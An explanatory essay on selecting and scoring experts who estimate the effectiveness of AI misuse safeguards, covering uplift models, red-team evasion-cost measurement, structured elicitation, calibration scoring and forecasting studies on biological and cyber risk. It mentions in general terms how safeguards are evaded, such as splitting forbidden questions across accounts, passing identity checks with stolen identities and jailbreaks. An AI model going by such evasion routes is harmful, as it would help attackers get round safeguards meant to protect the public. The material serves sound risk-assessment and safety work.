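# Choosing experts to estimate how well AI safeguards work: range of knowledge and conflicts of interest

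## What experts are asked to estimate about an AI safeguard

A misuse safeguard is a measure that makes an AI system harder to use for harm. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests or by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. Other safeguards operate outside the model. Classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, scan what users type and what the system answers. The company can also ban accounts or require proof of identity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has catalogued such measures for biological misuse and listed their weaknesses. Users can split a forbidden question into innocent-looking pieces spread over several accounts, or pass an identity check with a stolen identity. Safeguards therefore mostly slow misuse and seldom make it impossible. Judging a safeguard's value requires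 estimating how long it delays misuse and how much harm that delay prevents.

With a common harm such as burglary, one could compare houses that have alarms with houses that don't. No such comparison is available for catastrophic misuse of AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, judge that reports of AI-related incidents are too scarce for solid statistics and that old incidents are an uncertain guide to new models. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on how often they can be happening. But that limit doesn't show what effect a safeguard has, since an attack may not have happened because a model refused to help, because the would-be attacker lost interest, or because nobody intended to attack.

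Developers can test a safeguard by paying people to defeat it, a practice called red teaming. The tests measure how many hours this takes, or what share of harmful requests get through, but not the resulting risk. Linking the results to risk requires knowing which measure of a safeguard's strength to use and what value of it corresponds to a given level of risk, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers and outside researchers have begun using such tests to estimate residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. These estimates depend on quantities that nobody has measured, so modellers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates of them from experts, along with the experts' uncertainty and reasons.

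### What the estimates are for

Developers can use expert estimates in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches one for an imaginary developer. Its top claim is that, given the safeguards, the AI assistant does not pose more than a set amount of expected large-scale harm. Many of the supporting claims rest on "expert assessment". In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from the older field of safety engineering, criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release, whereas an aircraft engine's safety case is developed over the engine's whole life. They acknowledge that some risk always remains and that someone must be responsible for the decision to accept it.

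The "set amount" in the top claim is a risk threshold. AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are based on what a model can do rather than how much harm will follow. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to convert the companies' wording into expected harm, which they calculate as attempts per year times chance of success times harm per success. They then multiply by a factor for how the company releases the model, which is 1 for open public access through the company's servers, lower for restricted access and possibly higher when anyone can download the model. For cyberattacks, they give figures based on their own guesses, as placeholders until someone elicits proper estimates from experts. They decline to propose a threshold for biological attacks because the evidence is too thin. The release factor is the part of their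 cyber model closest to safeguards, and it has the weakest sourcing.

British safety law uses such numbers differently. In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal ruled that a precaution is "reasonably practicable", and so legally required, unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it averts. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure's benefits have to exceed its costs. The Health and Safety Executive's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that under the gross disproportion test, an owner may have to adopt a measure even if its costs exceed its benefits. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) The guide gives two extreme examples. An owner need not spend £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees, but obviously must spend it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. No formula sets the line between these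 cases, though the permitted disproportion grows with the size of the risk.

Feakins and colleagues want to apply this test to frontier AI. That would be a change, because *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the safety practices now emerging among AI developers are often inconsistent with established risk management. The test's results would also depend heavily on the estimates. For example, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* forecasts that if AI gave certain kinds of help to science graduates, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper equates this to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. A safeguard that removed even a hundredth of that harm would be worth $1 billion a year, and a developer could hardly reject it for costing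 $100 million. If the forecast harm were a thousand times smaller, the same safeguard would be worth only $1 million a year, and the developer would have a fair argument for leaving it out.

### The uplift model, step by step

Clymer and colleagues give a complete method for turning red-team results into a risk figure. They call it an uplift model, where uplift is the increase in risk that access to the AI system causes. The model assumes the attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The rest of the model is based on how a novice's chance of success rises with time spent. AI help shortens the time needed to reach a given chance of success, and a safeguard lengthens it again.

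The recipe starts with a world in which nobody has deployed the assistant. Write *a* for the expected number of attempts per year and *D* for the expected damage per successful attempt. Novices differ in how long they persist, so *f(t)* describes how the time invested, *t*, is spread across attempts. Finally *p_none(t)* is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds without the AI. The yearly risk is then

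R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The integral is only a weighted average: the chance of success at each length of attempt, weighted by how many attempts last that long.

(The equation printed in the paper has a different curve in this place, the one for novices who use an assistant *without* safeguards. That has to be a slip, since the authors define R(none) as the risk with no assistant deployed, and define p_none for that very case. The version above is corrected. Anyone who copied the printed one into a spreadsheet would find that uplift never rises above zero, because safeguards can only slow people down relative to an unsafeguarded assistant.)

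Experts are also asked to estimate two quantities for an unsafeguarded assistant, which answers every request: *p_pre(t)*, the chance of success after time *t* with its help, and *Q*, the number of hazardous requests a novice makes per unit of time.

Then the safeguards. Let *E(r)* be the evasion cost, meaning the total time a novice must spend getting past the safeguards to have *r* requests answered. Without safeguards, *r* requests take r/Q of working time. With them, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r). So the success curve with safeguards, *p_post*, is the old curve stretched out along the time axis:

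p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Evasion cost varies from person to person, and the paper treats it as a random quantity, so in practice the modeller has to take account of a spread of such curves. The last two steps are short:

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Uplift = R(post) − R(none)

As an invented example, suppose there are 10 attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people. Half the novices give up after 60 days and half after 180. Their chances of success are 0.1% and 0.5% without AI, and 1% and 4% with an unsafeguarded assistant. Multiplying the average chance by the number of attempts and the deaths per success gives 30 expected deaths a year without AI and 250 with it. Suppose safeguards then add a day of evasion to each request. A novice who makes two requests per working day spends only a third of the time on real progress. One who persists for 180 days gets as far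 as an unhindered novice would in 60, which gives a 1% chance of success. One who quits at 60 days gets as far as an unhindered novice would in 20, which we can assume gives a 0.2% chance. Expected deaths come to 60 a year, so the uplift is 30 deaths a year with safeguards, compared with 220 without them.

Clymer and colleagues are explicit about where each input comes from.

| Input | Meaning | Source |
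|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Threat model experts |
| D | Damage per successful attempt | Threat model experts |
| f(t) | How long attackers persist | Threat model experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success without AI | Threat model experts |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success with unsafeguarded AI | Threat model experts, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities |
| Q | Hazardous requests per unit of time | Threat model experts, using the same tests |
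| E(r) | Evasion cost | Red-team tests of the safeguards |

Six of the seven inputs are expert judgements, two of them informed by test results. The seventh is measured, but it also depends on expert judgement, because threat model experts write the set of harmful requests that the red team tries to get answered. If that set is unrepresentative, the measured hours were spent on the wrong requests. The developer handles account bans separately, because a red team that kept losing its accounts would have little time left to find jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer what it should refuse). Instead, the developer tells red teamers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks, and experts adjust for the illegal methods that this team cannot try.

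Not every input matters for every purpose. In the invented example, the safeguards removed 190 of the 220 deaths that AI would have added, or about 86%. If there were ten times as many attempts, the share would still be 86%, because *a* and *D* multiply every term equally. A panel could therefore be very wrong about *a* and *D* and still be right about the share of AI-caused risk that a safeguard removes. But it could not tell whether the remaining risk is below a threshold, or whether the safeguard's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, because these judgments depend on the absolute number of deaths.

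That convenient result depends on assuming that the number of attempts is the same whether or not the assistant exists, and that AI affects risk only by changing the time an attacker needs. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. Murray and colleagues drop the assumption of a fixed number of attempts. They estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes, because they think AI may draw in new attackers as well as speed up existing ones. Their companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), does this for nine kinds of cyberattack and also allows AI to change the harm per attack. This approach is more realistic, but it requires experts to estimate more parameters.

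### Four kinds of expert

"Threat model expert" is a loose term, and the paper's table of definitions does not include it. The people who could plausibly supply these numbers fall into four groups. Threat specialists, such as biosecurity researchers and network intrusion investigators, know how attacks of a given kind are carried out or stopped. AI red teamers try to defeat the safeguards of AI systems, whether as employees, as contractors or for bounties. The uplift model uses the hours they spend working, not their opinions, which is why the paper attaches conditions to their pay and shareholdings. Safeguard engineers build or run the safeguards, usually for the company whose product is being assessed. Generalist forecasters need no background in the subject. Organisers pick them for their record of accurate probability forecasts across many topics, and the best are called superforecasters.

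Real panels have mixed these groups. The panel for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* had 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the bioterrorism estimate quoted earlier.

### How an elicitation round works

Several of these projects use or recommend the IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) protocol. It grew out of Australian biosecurity work, and the standard description is *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018).

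Each expert first studies the questions alone and submits private estimates. An analyst plots everyone's answers under code names and returns them to the group. A facilitator then leads a discussion in which the experts compare evidence and check whether they interpreted the questions the same way, but they don't have to agree. Afterwards each expert gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these, usually by taking a simple average.

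For a quantity such as attempts per year, the expert answers four questions, which Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, put in this order:

1. How low could the value plausibly be?
2. How high could it plausibly be?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How sure are you, as a percentage, that the truth falls inside the range you have just given?

Experts give the lowest and highest values first so that they think about the extremes before fixing on a best guess. Their confidence in the range must be between 50% and 100%. Because this confidence may differ between experts, the analyst rescales all the ranges to a common level, often 80%, by stretching or shrinking each side in proportion. For example, if an expert gives a lowest value of 2 attempts a year, a highest of 20 and a best guess of 5, with 60% confidence, the rescaled range is 1 to 25.

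Hemming and colleagues illustrate the effect of the discussion with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one put it at 0.50 or lower, but the remaining answer was so large that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. Because the example was chosen as an illustration, it provides little evidence of how often the procedure works this well. But it shows how far one person can shift a plain average when a quantity has no upper limit, as with the number of attempts per year and the damage per attack. Later comparisons across 73 elicitation studies found that averaging the ends of people's ranges does worse than fitting a distribution to each expert's answers and averaging the distributions. Hemming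 and colleagues concede that it is still an open question which method is better.

They recommend 10 to 20 participants, though going beyond about a dozen helps only a little, and no more than 15 to 20 questions a day. Those limits are hard to keep to with AI risk models. Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate each parameter once for each of about five levels of AI capability. They typically name the hardest benchmark task that an AI system can solve and ask how likely a criminal group with that system would be to develop a certain piece of malware. They also brought in superforecasters to question the specialists' reasoning during the discussion. A single risk model could take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare mix of skills.

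While preparing the baseline figures, they also tested whether a specialist was really scrutinising the numbers. They gave a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and his field has plenty of data on past attacks. Most of the inputs in the table above have no true value that a reviewer could compare them against. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that structure improves judgements without guaranteeing accuracy, and that expert estimates usually can't be checked where they are most needed. The choice of experts therefore matters a great deal. Jiang and colleagues, writing about clinical trials, advise giving priority to impartial experts who have no part in the trial. Applied strictly to an AI safeguard, that advice would exclude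 the engineers who built it.

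## Subject knowledge, skill with probabilities and reputation

An expert with nothing at stake can still give a bad estimate. People use the word "expert" without distinguishing three things: knowledge of a subject, skill at turning that knowledge into sound probabilities, and a reputation for knowing the subject. Sound probabilities depend mostly on calibration. When a well-calibrated person calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen.

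Suppose a ransomware gang has broken into 20 companies and will go on to seize administrator control in ten of them. Three people, who don't know which ten, give a probability for each company. An investigator with fifteen years of experience in such cases answers 99% for ten companies and 1% for the rest, and she is on the right side in 16 of the 20. She knows the subject, but the gang succeeds at two of the ten companies she put at 1%. The true rate for that group was therefore 20%, and a risk model that used her 1% would be wrong by a factor of 20 at that step. A generalist who has never read a network log looks up how often gangs manage this, finds that it's about half the time, and answers 50% for every company. His calibration is perfect, but he can't tell which companies are more likely to lose control. The third person is a popular conference speaker who last handled a break-in ten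 years ago, and the other two would defer to him. He also answers 99% and 1%, but he is right about only ten companies, which is no better than chance.

Someone choosing a panel can judge reputation from a CV and check knowledge with a little effort. CVs don't show calibration, though, and few people outside forecasting tournaments have any record of theirs.

### Predicting how novices would do in a laboratory

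There is seldom a chance to see which kind of expert gets closest to the truth. A randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, provided one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. Their tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All participants received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but nobody taught them any biology. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The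 main measure was the share who finished all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus in the cells.

Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict that share for each arm of the trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Hong and colleagues had also needed their own guess to decide how many people to recruit.

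| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Trial team's planning figures | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the bench work best but made the least accurate forecasts. Their medians imply that about 23 novices would finish without AI and 31 with it, but only five and four did. The trial team also greatly overestimated how many would finish, despite having consulted experts and run pilot tests. People who do this work every day may forget how hard it is to begin, which would explain the errors on the DNA and virus tasks but not on cell culture. The team had expected novices to struggle with cell culture because it depends on a trained eye and hand, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it.

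The ranking of the groups is less certain than the table suggests. Parry and colleagues ran t-tests, which measure how easily chance alone could produce a gap between two averages, and none of the gaps was significant at the usual 5% level. For virologists against everyone else, the p-values were 0.065 in the AI arm and 0.179 in the internet arm. For superforecasters against all the specialists together, they were 0.239 and 0.727. A few very high guesses in a small group can obscure a difference in a test of averages even when the medians are well apart, so the bootstrap they also ran is more informative. It repeatedly draws new groups at random from the real respondents, allowing repeats, and counts how often the same pattern appears. Superforecasters came out lowest, biosecurity experts next and virologists highest in more than 75% of the draws. Parry and colleagues call this ordering robust,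 which seems generous for a pattern that may have failed in nearly a quarter of the draws. They also warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result.

Which group did best also depends on which number is needed. A risk model uses the chances of success with and without AI, and the ratio between them matters a great deal. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI doubles a novice's chance of success, while the virologists' medians imply an increase of a third. Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model that pooled evidence from all the tasks. For the three core tasks, it gave a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. That estimate almost exactly matches the virologists' ratio, but the range also includes a doubling, and dividing one median by another is a crude guide to what any single virologist believed. So few participants finished that the trial had only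 about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results show that the virologists' predicted success rates were too high, but they can't settle which group judged the effect of AI better.

It was reasonable to expect a large effect. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a separate study, found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The forecasters overestimated how much of that help would carry over to physical laboratory work.

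The AI models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, so these forecasts correspond to only two inputs of the uplift model, the chance of success without AI and the chance with an unsafeguarded assistant. Nobody had to predict how long a classifier would delay a novice. A virologist who misjudges how students perform in the lab might also misjudge that delay, or might have no view on it.

Skill at predicting the trial also made only a modest difference to forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk, the figure a risk model would use. The same 77 people estimated the chance that human action, accidental or deliberate, would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people who had done best on 12 questions about the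 trial, of whom ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. This group's median was 0.18%. When 65 of the original forecasters answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute made a broader comparison in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, climate and biology. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the institute's scores for the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by September 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Among participants, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public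 scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. Some mix of knowledge and practice evidently improves accuracy a lot, but past a certain point it hardly mattered which kind a person had.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. The individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the present trend will continue". Those rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

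The near-tie between superforecasters and experts did not hold for questions about AI. Across four benchmark questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that then occurred, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Superforecasters were closer on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50, and the real price was $7.50. Together with the laboratory trial, these results suggest that superforecasters tend to expect less to happen than specialists do. That made them more accurate about hydrogen and novices in the laboratory, but less accurate about AI benchmarks. The pattern comes from only a handful of cases, but it should worry anyone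 using superforecasters to estimate the help an attacker would get from a much more capable AI model.

The tournament also gives reason to be careful with labels such as "expert" and "superforecaster". *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Williams, reports that eight of the 14 participants classed as biorisk experts were graduate students, and that only seven of the 14 were left by the final survey. The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was about 1%, compared with about 0.01% for the superforecasters. The accuracy scores don't help to choose between these estimates, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation across the tournament between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk. Williams also points out that superforecasters earned their reputation on short-run questions.

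### Reputation as a guide

Organisers who can't observe experts' calibration tend to rely on standing in the field instead. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested how well that works. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 professionals from medicine, animal and plant health, ecology and similar fields. Participants first described their training and experience to one another, then privately rated from 0 to 10 how well each person present, including themselves, would do on a set of questions. After that, they answered five to ten factual questions from their own field, discussed the answers, and answered again.

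People's scores for their own expertise closely matched the scores their colleagues gave them, with a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was true even in workshops where most participants were strangers and had only a one-minute introduction to judge by. The scores also rose with years of experience, but they did not reliably track accuracy. Burgman and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's standing and their accuracy before and after discussion in each workshop, and none of the twelve correlations was statistically significant.

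This evidence against reputation is weaker than it first appears. In a group of 20, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to count as significant, and five or ten questions give only a rough measure of anyone's accuracy. Nine of the twelve correlations were in the direction expected if better-regarded experts are more accurate, and three of the six measured after discussion were between 0.33 and 0.47. Reputation may therefore help a little in predicting accuracy. But it is a poor basis for choosing between two qualified people, and a worse one for adopting the most senior person's estimate as the final answer. In five of the six workshops, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as the best-regarded member's first answers, or more accurate. In the sixth, that member was the second most accurate participant and did slightly better than the group's average.

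A later study with 76 participants, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, used questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Academic title, age, type of employer and previous work as an adviser on the reef made no clear difference to accuracy or calibration. There was some evidence that people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than those who had published none. As in the tournament, a basic level of knowledge seemed to help, but further marks of seniority added little.

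### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, has advocated this since the 1980s. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe his method, known as the classical model. The analyst asks the experts two kinds of question. Target questions are the ones the study is meant to answer. Calibration questions are ones whose answers the experts don't know, but the analyst knows or will learn before the study ends. They must come from the same field as the target questions, so almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, are unsuitable.

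For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert judges that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. The true value should fall between the low and high values nine times in ten.

Suppose an expert has answered ten calibration questions. If she is well calibrated, she should expect one true value to fall outside her ranges. Two or three misses could be bad luck. The analyst calculates how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to miss at least that often. For three or more misses this is 1 minus the chances of none, one and two:

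1 − (0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸) = 1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194) = 0.07

| Misses in ten | Chance that a well-calibrated expert misses at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.2% |

This probability is the expert's score for statistical accuracy. The full version of the score also depends on where the true values fall relative to her middle values. But an expert can avoid misses by giving ranges so wide that they are useless, like the generalist who answered 50% for every company. So the analyst also gives a score for information, which is higher when the ranges are narrower, and multiplies the two scores.

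Suppose one expert misses once and has an information score of 1, while another gives much narrower ranges, for an information score of 3, but misses four times. Multiplying each expert's accuracy score by their information score gives 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 for the first and 0.013 × 3 = 0.039 for the second, so the first gets about 17 times the weight when the analyst combines their answers to the target questions. The method deliberately favors accuracy. Within one study, information scores usually differ by a factor of about three and accuracy scores by factors of hundreds or more, so experts can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges. The analyst can also set a minimum accuracy score and give no weight to anyone below it.

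Across 33 studies between 2006 and March 2015, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of experts were statistically accurate on this test. Weighting experts by their scores gave more accurate and more informative results than a plain average. Weights will always look good on the questions used to set them, so a fair comparison sets the weights on some questions and checks them on others.

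Only one of the 124 participants in Burgman's workshops refused to let the organisers use their answers, so asking distinguished people to take a test may not drive many of them away.

### What the test questions for AI safeguards could be

The hard part is finding calibration questions. TU Delft's *Questions of interest and calibration questions*, from a course on Cooke's method, recommends basing them on unpublished official data, ideally due for release soon after the experts answer. Burgman and colleagues also suggest using results from earlier case studies and data from other places. For AI safeguards, only some inputs of the uplift model have plausible candidates.

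| Input | Possible test question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion cost | How many hours will the next red team need to get ten harmful requests answered? | Paid testers may differ from real attackers |
| Delay from account bans | What share of banned users opened a new account within a month, according to unpublished company records? | The company counts only those it recognises |
| Chance of success with and without AI | What will an unpublished trial with novices find? | Such trials are few, costly and short |
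| Cyberattacks per year | How many ransomware attacks of a given kind will next quarter's industry report count? | Nobody can say how many involved AI |
| Biological attacks per year, and deaths per attack | None that is close | Almost no events to ask about |

The red-team question is the most attractive because developers run such tests often and each one yields a number. Safeguard engineers may already know their own company's results, so the analyst would have to test them on another company's safeguard. For trials with novices, Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI would like to register predictions of cybersecurity experiments in advance, which they expect to be the least noisy check available. The Active Site forecasts were a similar exercise in biology. Security firms' figures on real attacks are harder to use because AI models and attackers' habits change at the same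 time, which makes their effects difficult to separate.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, describes further problems with incident records. Sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did, and the databases of software flaws used in cybersecurity typically don't record whether AI played a part. As more attackers use AI, data on attacks without it will also become scarcer, so even the baseline will get harder to check.

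Biological attacks pose another problem besides missing data. Colson and Cooke note that there may be no predictive expertise to find when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave, and the number of people who will attempt an attack next year is such an outcome. An analyst could still test a threat specialist on questions about red-team hours or laboratory trials, and a bad score would be a reason to distrust any very narrow range the specialist gave for the number of attempts. A good score would be weaker evidence, because short-run accuracy had little to do with long-run beliefs in the tournament.

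Experts can also be tested without a known true answer, by planting a wrong one and seeing whether they object. Murray and colleagues did this with the cybersecurity reviewer who challenged all three of the falsified probabilities among his twelve. The result looks more modest in their log of the experiment. They had warned him that the scenario might contain false values, though not how many or where. They had raised the chance that the attackers get malicious code to run from 50% to 85%, and he called the figures "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. They had also raised the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, and he again found the estimates a little high. He firmly rebutted only the last change, which cut the chance of collecting the victim's files from 90% to 25%, replying that this step would not be much of an obstacle.

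Each time, his view was nearer to the original figure than to the false one, so he clearly knew the subject. But the original figures were estimates from sources that Murray and colleagues marked as weak, so he was agreeing with the team rather than with a known truth. The log also covers only the three fakes, and without his comments on the nine genuine estimates, we can't tell how readily he called any number too high. Mild objections are also easy to dismiss, yet if every probability in a twelve-step chain is a tenth too high, the estimated chance of completing the chain is about three times too high.

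Recognising a wrong number is also easier than producing a right one, so Murray and colleagues give their specialists forecasting advice, carefully worded questions and simple calibration exercises before asking for estimates. The alternative is to start with people who are already good at probabilities and give them the facts. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that superforecasters could match specialists on some tasks, but doubted that they could do so on highly technical ones, such as judging whether a particular AI capability would help with a particular step of a cyberattack. They also thought that useful estimates required people who understand both the kind of attack and AI development, and that such people are very rare.

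## Covering a causal chain that no single expert knows

If hardly anyone understands both an attack and the AI system that might help with it, the organisers of a panel have to assemble that knowledge from several people. Domain coverage is the extent to which a panel contains real knowledge of every parameter it has to estimate. The argument for caring about it has three premises:

1. The causal chain, from a person's intention to cause harm to the harm itself, crosses several fields.
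2. Knowledge of one field does not carry over to the next.
3. An expert who doesn't know a parameter will usually still give a number for it, and in the result that number looks like all the others.

If these three premises are all true, a panel of excellent people can produce a bad estimate without anyone noticing. Misuse models multiply most of their inputs, so if nine estimates are sound and one is ten times too high, the answer will also be ten times too high. But the evidence is stronger for some of the premises than for others.

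### How many fields the chain crosses

The uplift model alone draws on at least four fields. Researchers who study crime and terrorism know most about how many attempts attackers make and how long they persist. Laboratory biologists or network intruders know most about how likely an attempt is to succeed, AI red teamers about evasion cost, and epidemiologists or economists about damage.

Assessing safeguards against biological attacks takes several kinds of expertise. Anterola and colleagues divide such an attack into six stages and name the main obstacle at each. Planning depends mostly on information, while later stages depend on materials, hands-on laboratory skill, and whether DNA suppliers and disease surveillance catch the attacker. In July 2026 they called for panels of biosecurity specialists who can estimate from an AI system's test scores how much real-world help it would give,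 biological-weapons experts who can judge whether a scenario is realistic, and biodefence practitioners who know how well each barrier is likely to hold.

Nobody on that list works on AI safeguards, and the same paper's part on cyberattacks shows that safeguards themselves span several specialties. Estimating how much a restricted release reduces harm requires knowing how often identity checks accept a false identity, how often jailbreaks succeed, how easily criminals take over accounts, and how well the company protects the model's weights (the file that lets anyone run it). Someone who specializes in defeating classifiers has no special knowledge of forged passports. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on these questions scattered among standards bodies, certification laboratories and security reports, and suspect that some of it isn't public.

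The problem is milder for cyberattacks, because cybersecurity is closer to AI than biology is. Murray and colleagues expect more people to know both cybersecurity and AI than both biology and AI. Cybersecurity specialists can also look up records of decades of breaches and software flaws, including ones outside their daily work.

A forecast about the Active Site laboratory trial gives some idea of how much any one field leaves out. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found AI made novices five times as successful. The forecasters estimated that, given that result, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Presumably they were considering what the trial left out, such as accidents, attackers who are already skilled, and the stages after the laboratory work.

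### How far knowledge carries over

The virologists' poor predictions for that trial suggest that knowing the bench work isn't enough to predict how beginners will cope with it. The 2025 survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* is a better test, because people who know biology answered questions about the progress of AI.

Its 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that human action would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The specialists' median was 0.3%. They then made the same estimate assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability by early 2026. The median rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems in troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

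Participants also estimated when AI would match the top team, and most thought this would happen after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also gained a second listed ability, strong performance on long questions about biological threats. By April 2026 the best models scored about 52% on the virology test, against about 22% for expert virologists, according to figures that Anterola and colleagues collected.

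An error about dates sounds harmless when the main questions begin with "suppose". But it affects the 0.3%, which is supposed to take account of whatever AI can do by 2028. Take a participant who gives a 10% chance that AI will match the virologists in time, and who thinks the yearly risk is 1.5% if it does and 0.17% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is

0.10 × 1.5% + 0.90 × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%

Once she learns that AI has matched them, she has to say 1.5% to be consistent. That is five times her earlier answer, though her knowledge of biology hasn't changed.

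People may not revise their estimates the way they said they would once the supposed event happens. The 77 forecasters in the Active Site study made their predictions after o3 had passed the mark, and their median for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. This isn't a clean test, because they were a different group answering a slightly broader question, but it is a reason to treat the 1.5% with some caution.

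The survey's superforecasters also predicted dates for AI that were years too late, so ignorance specific to biologists can't be the whole explanation. The survey had no separate group of AI specialists for comparison, and their predictions might have been too late as well. The survey does show that expertise in virology didn't prevent virologists from misjudging when AI would pass a virology test.

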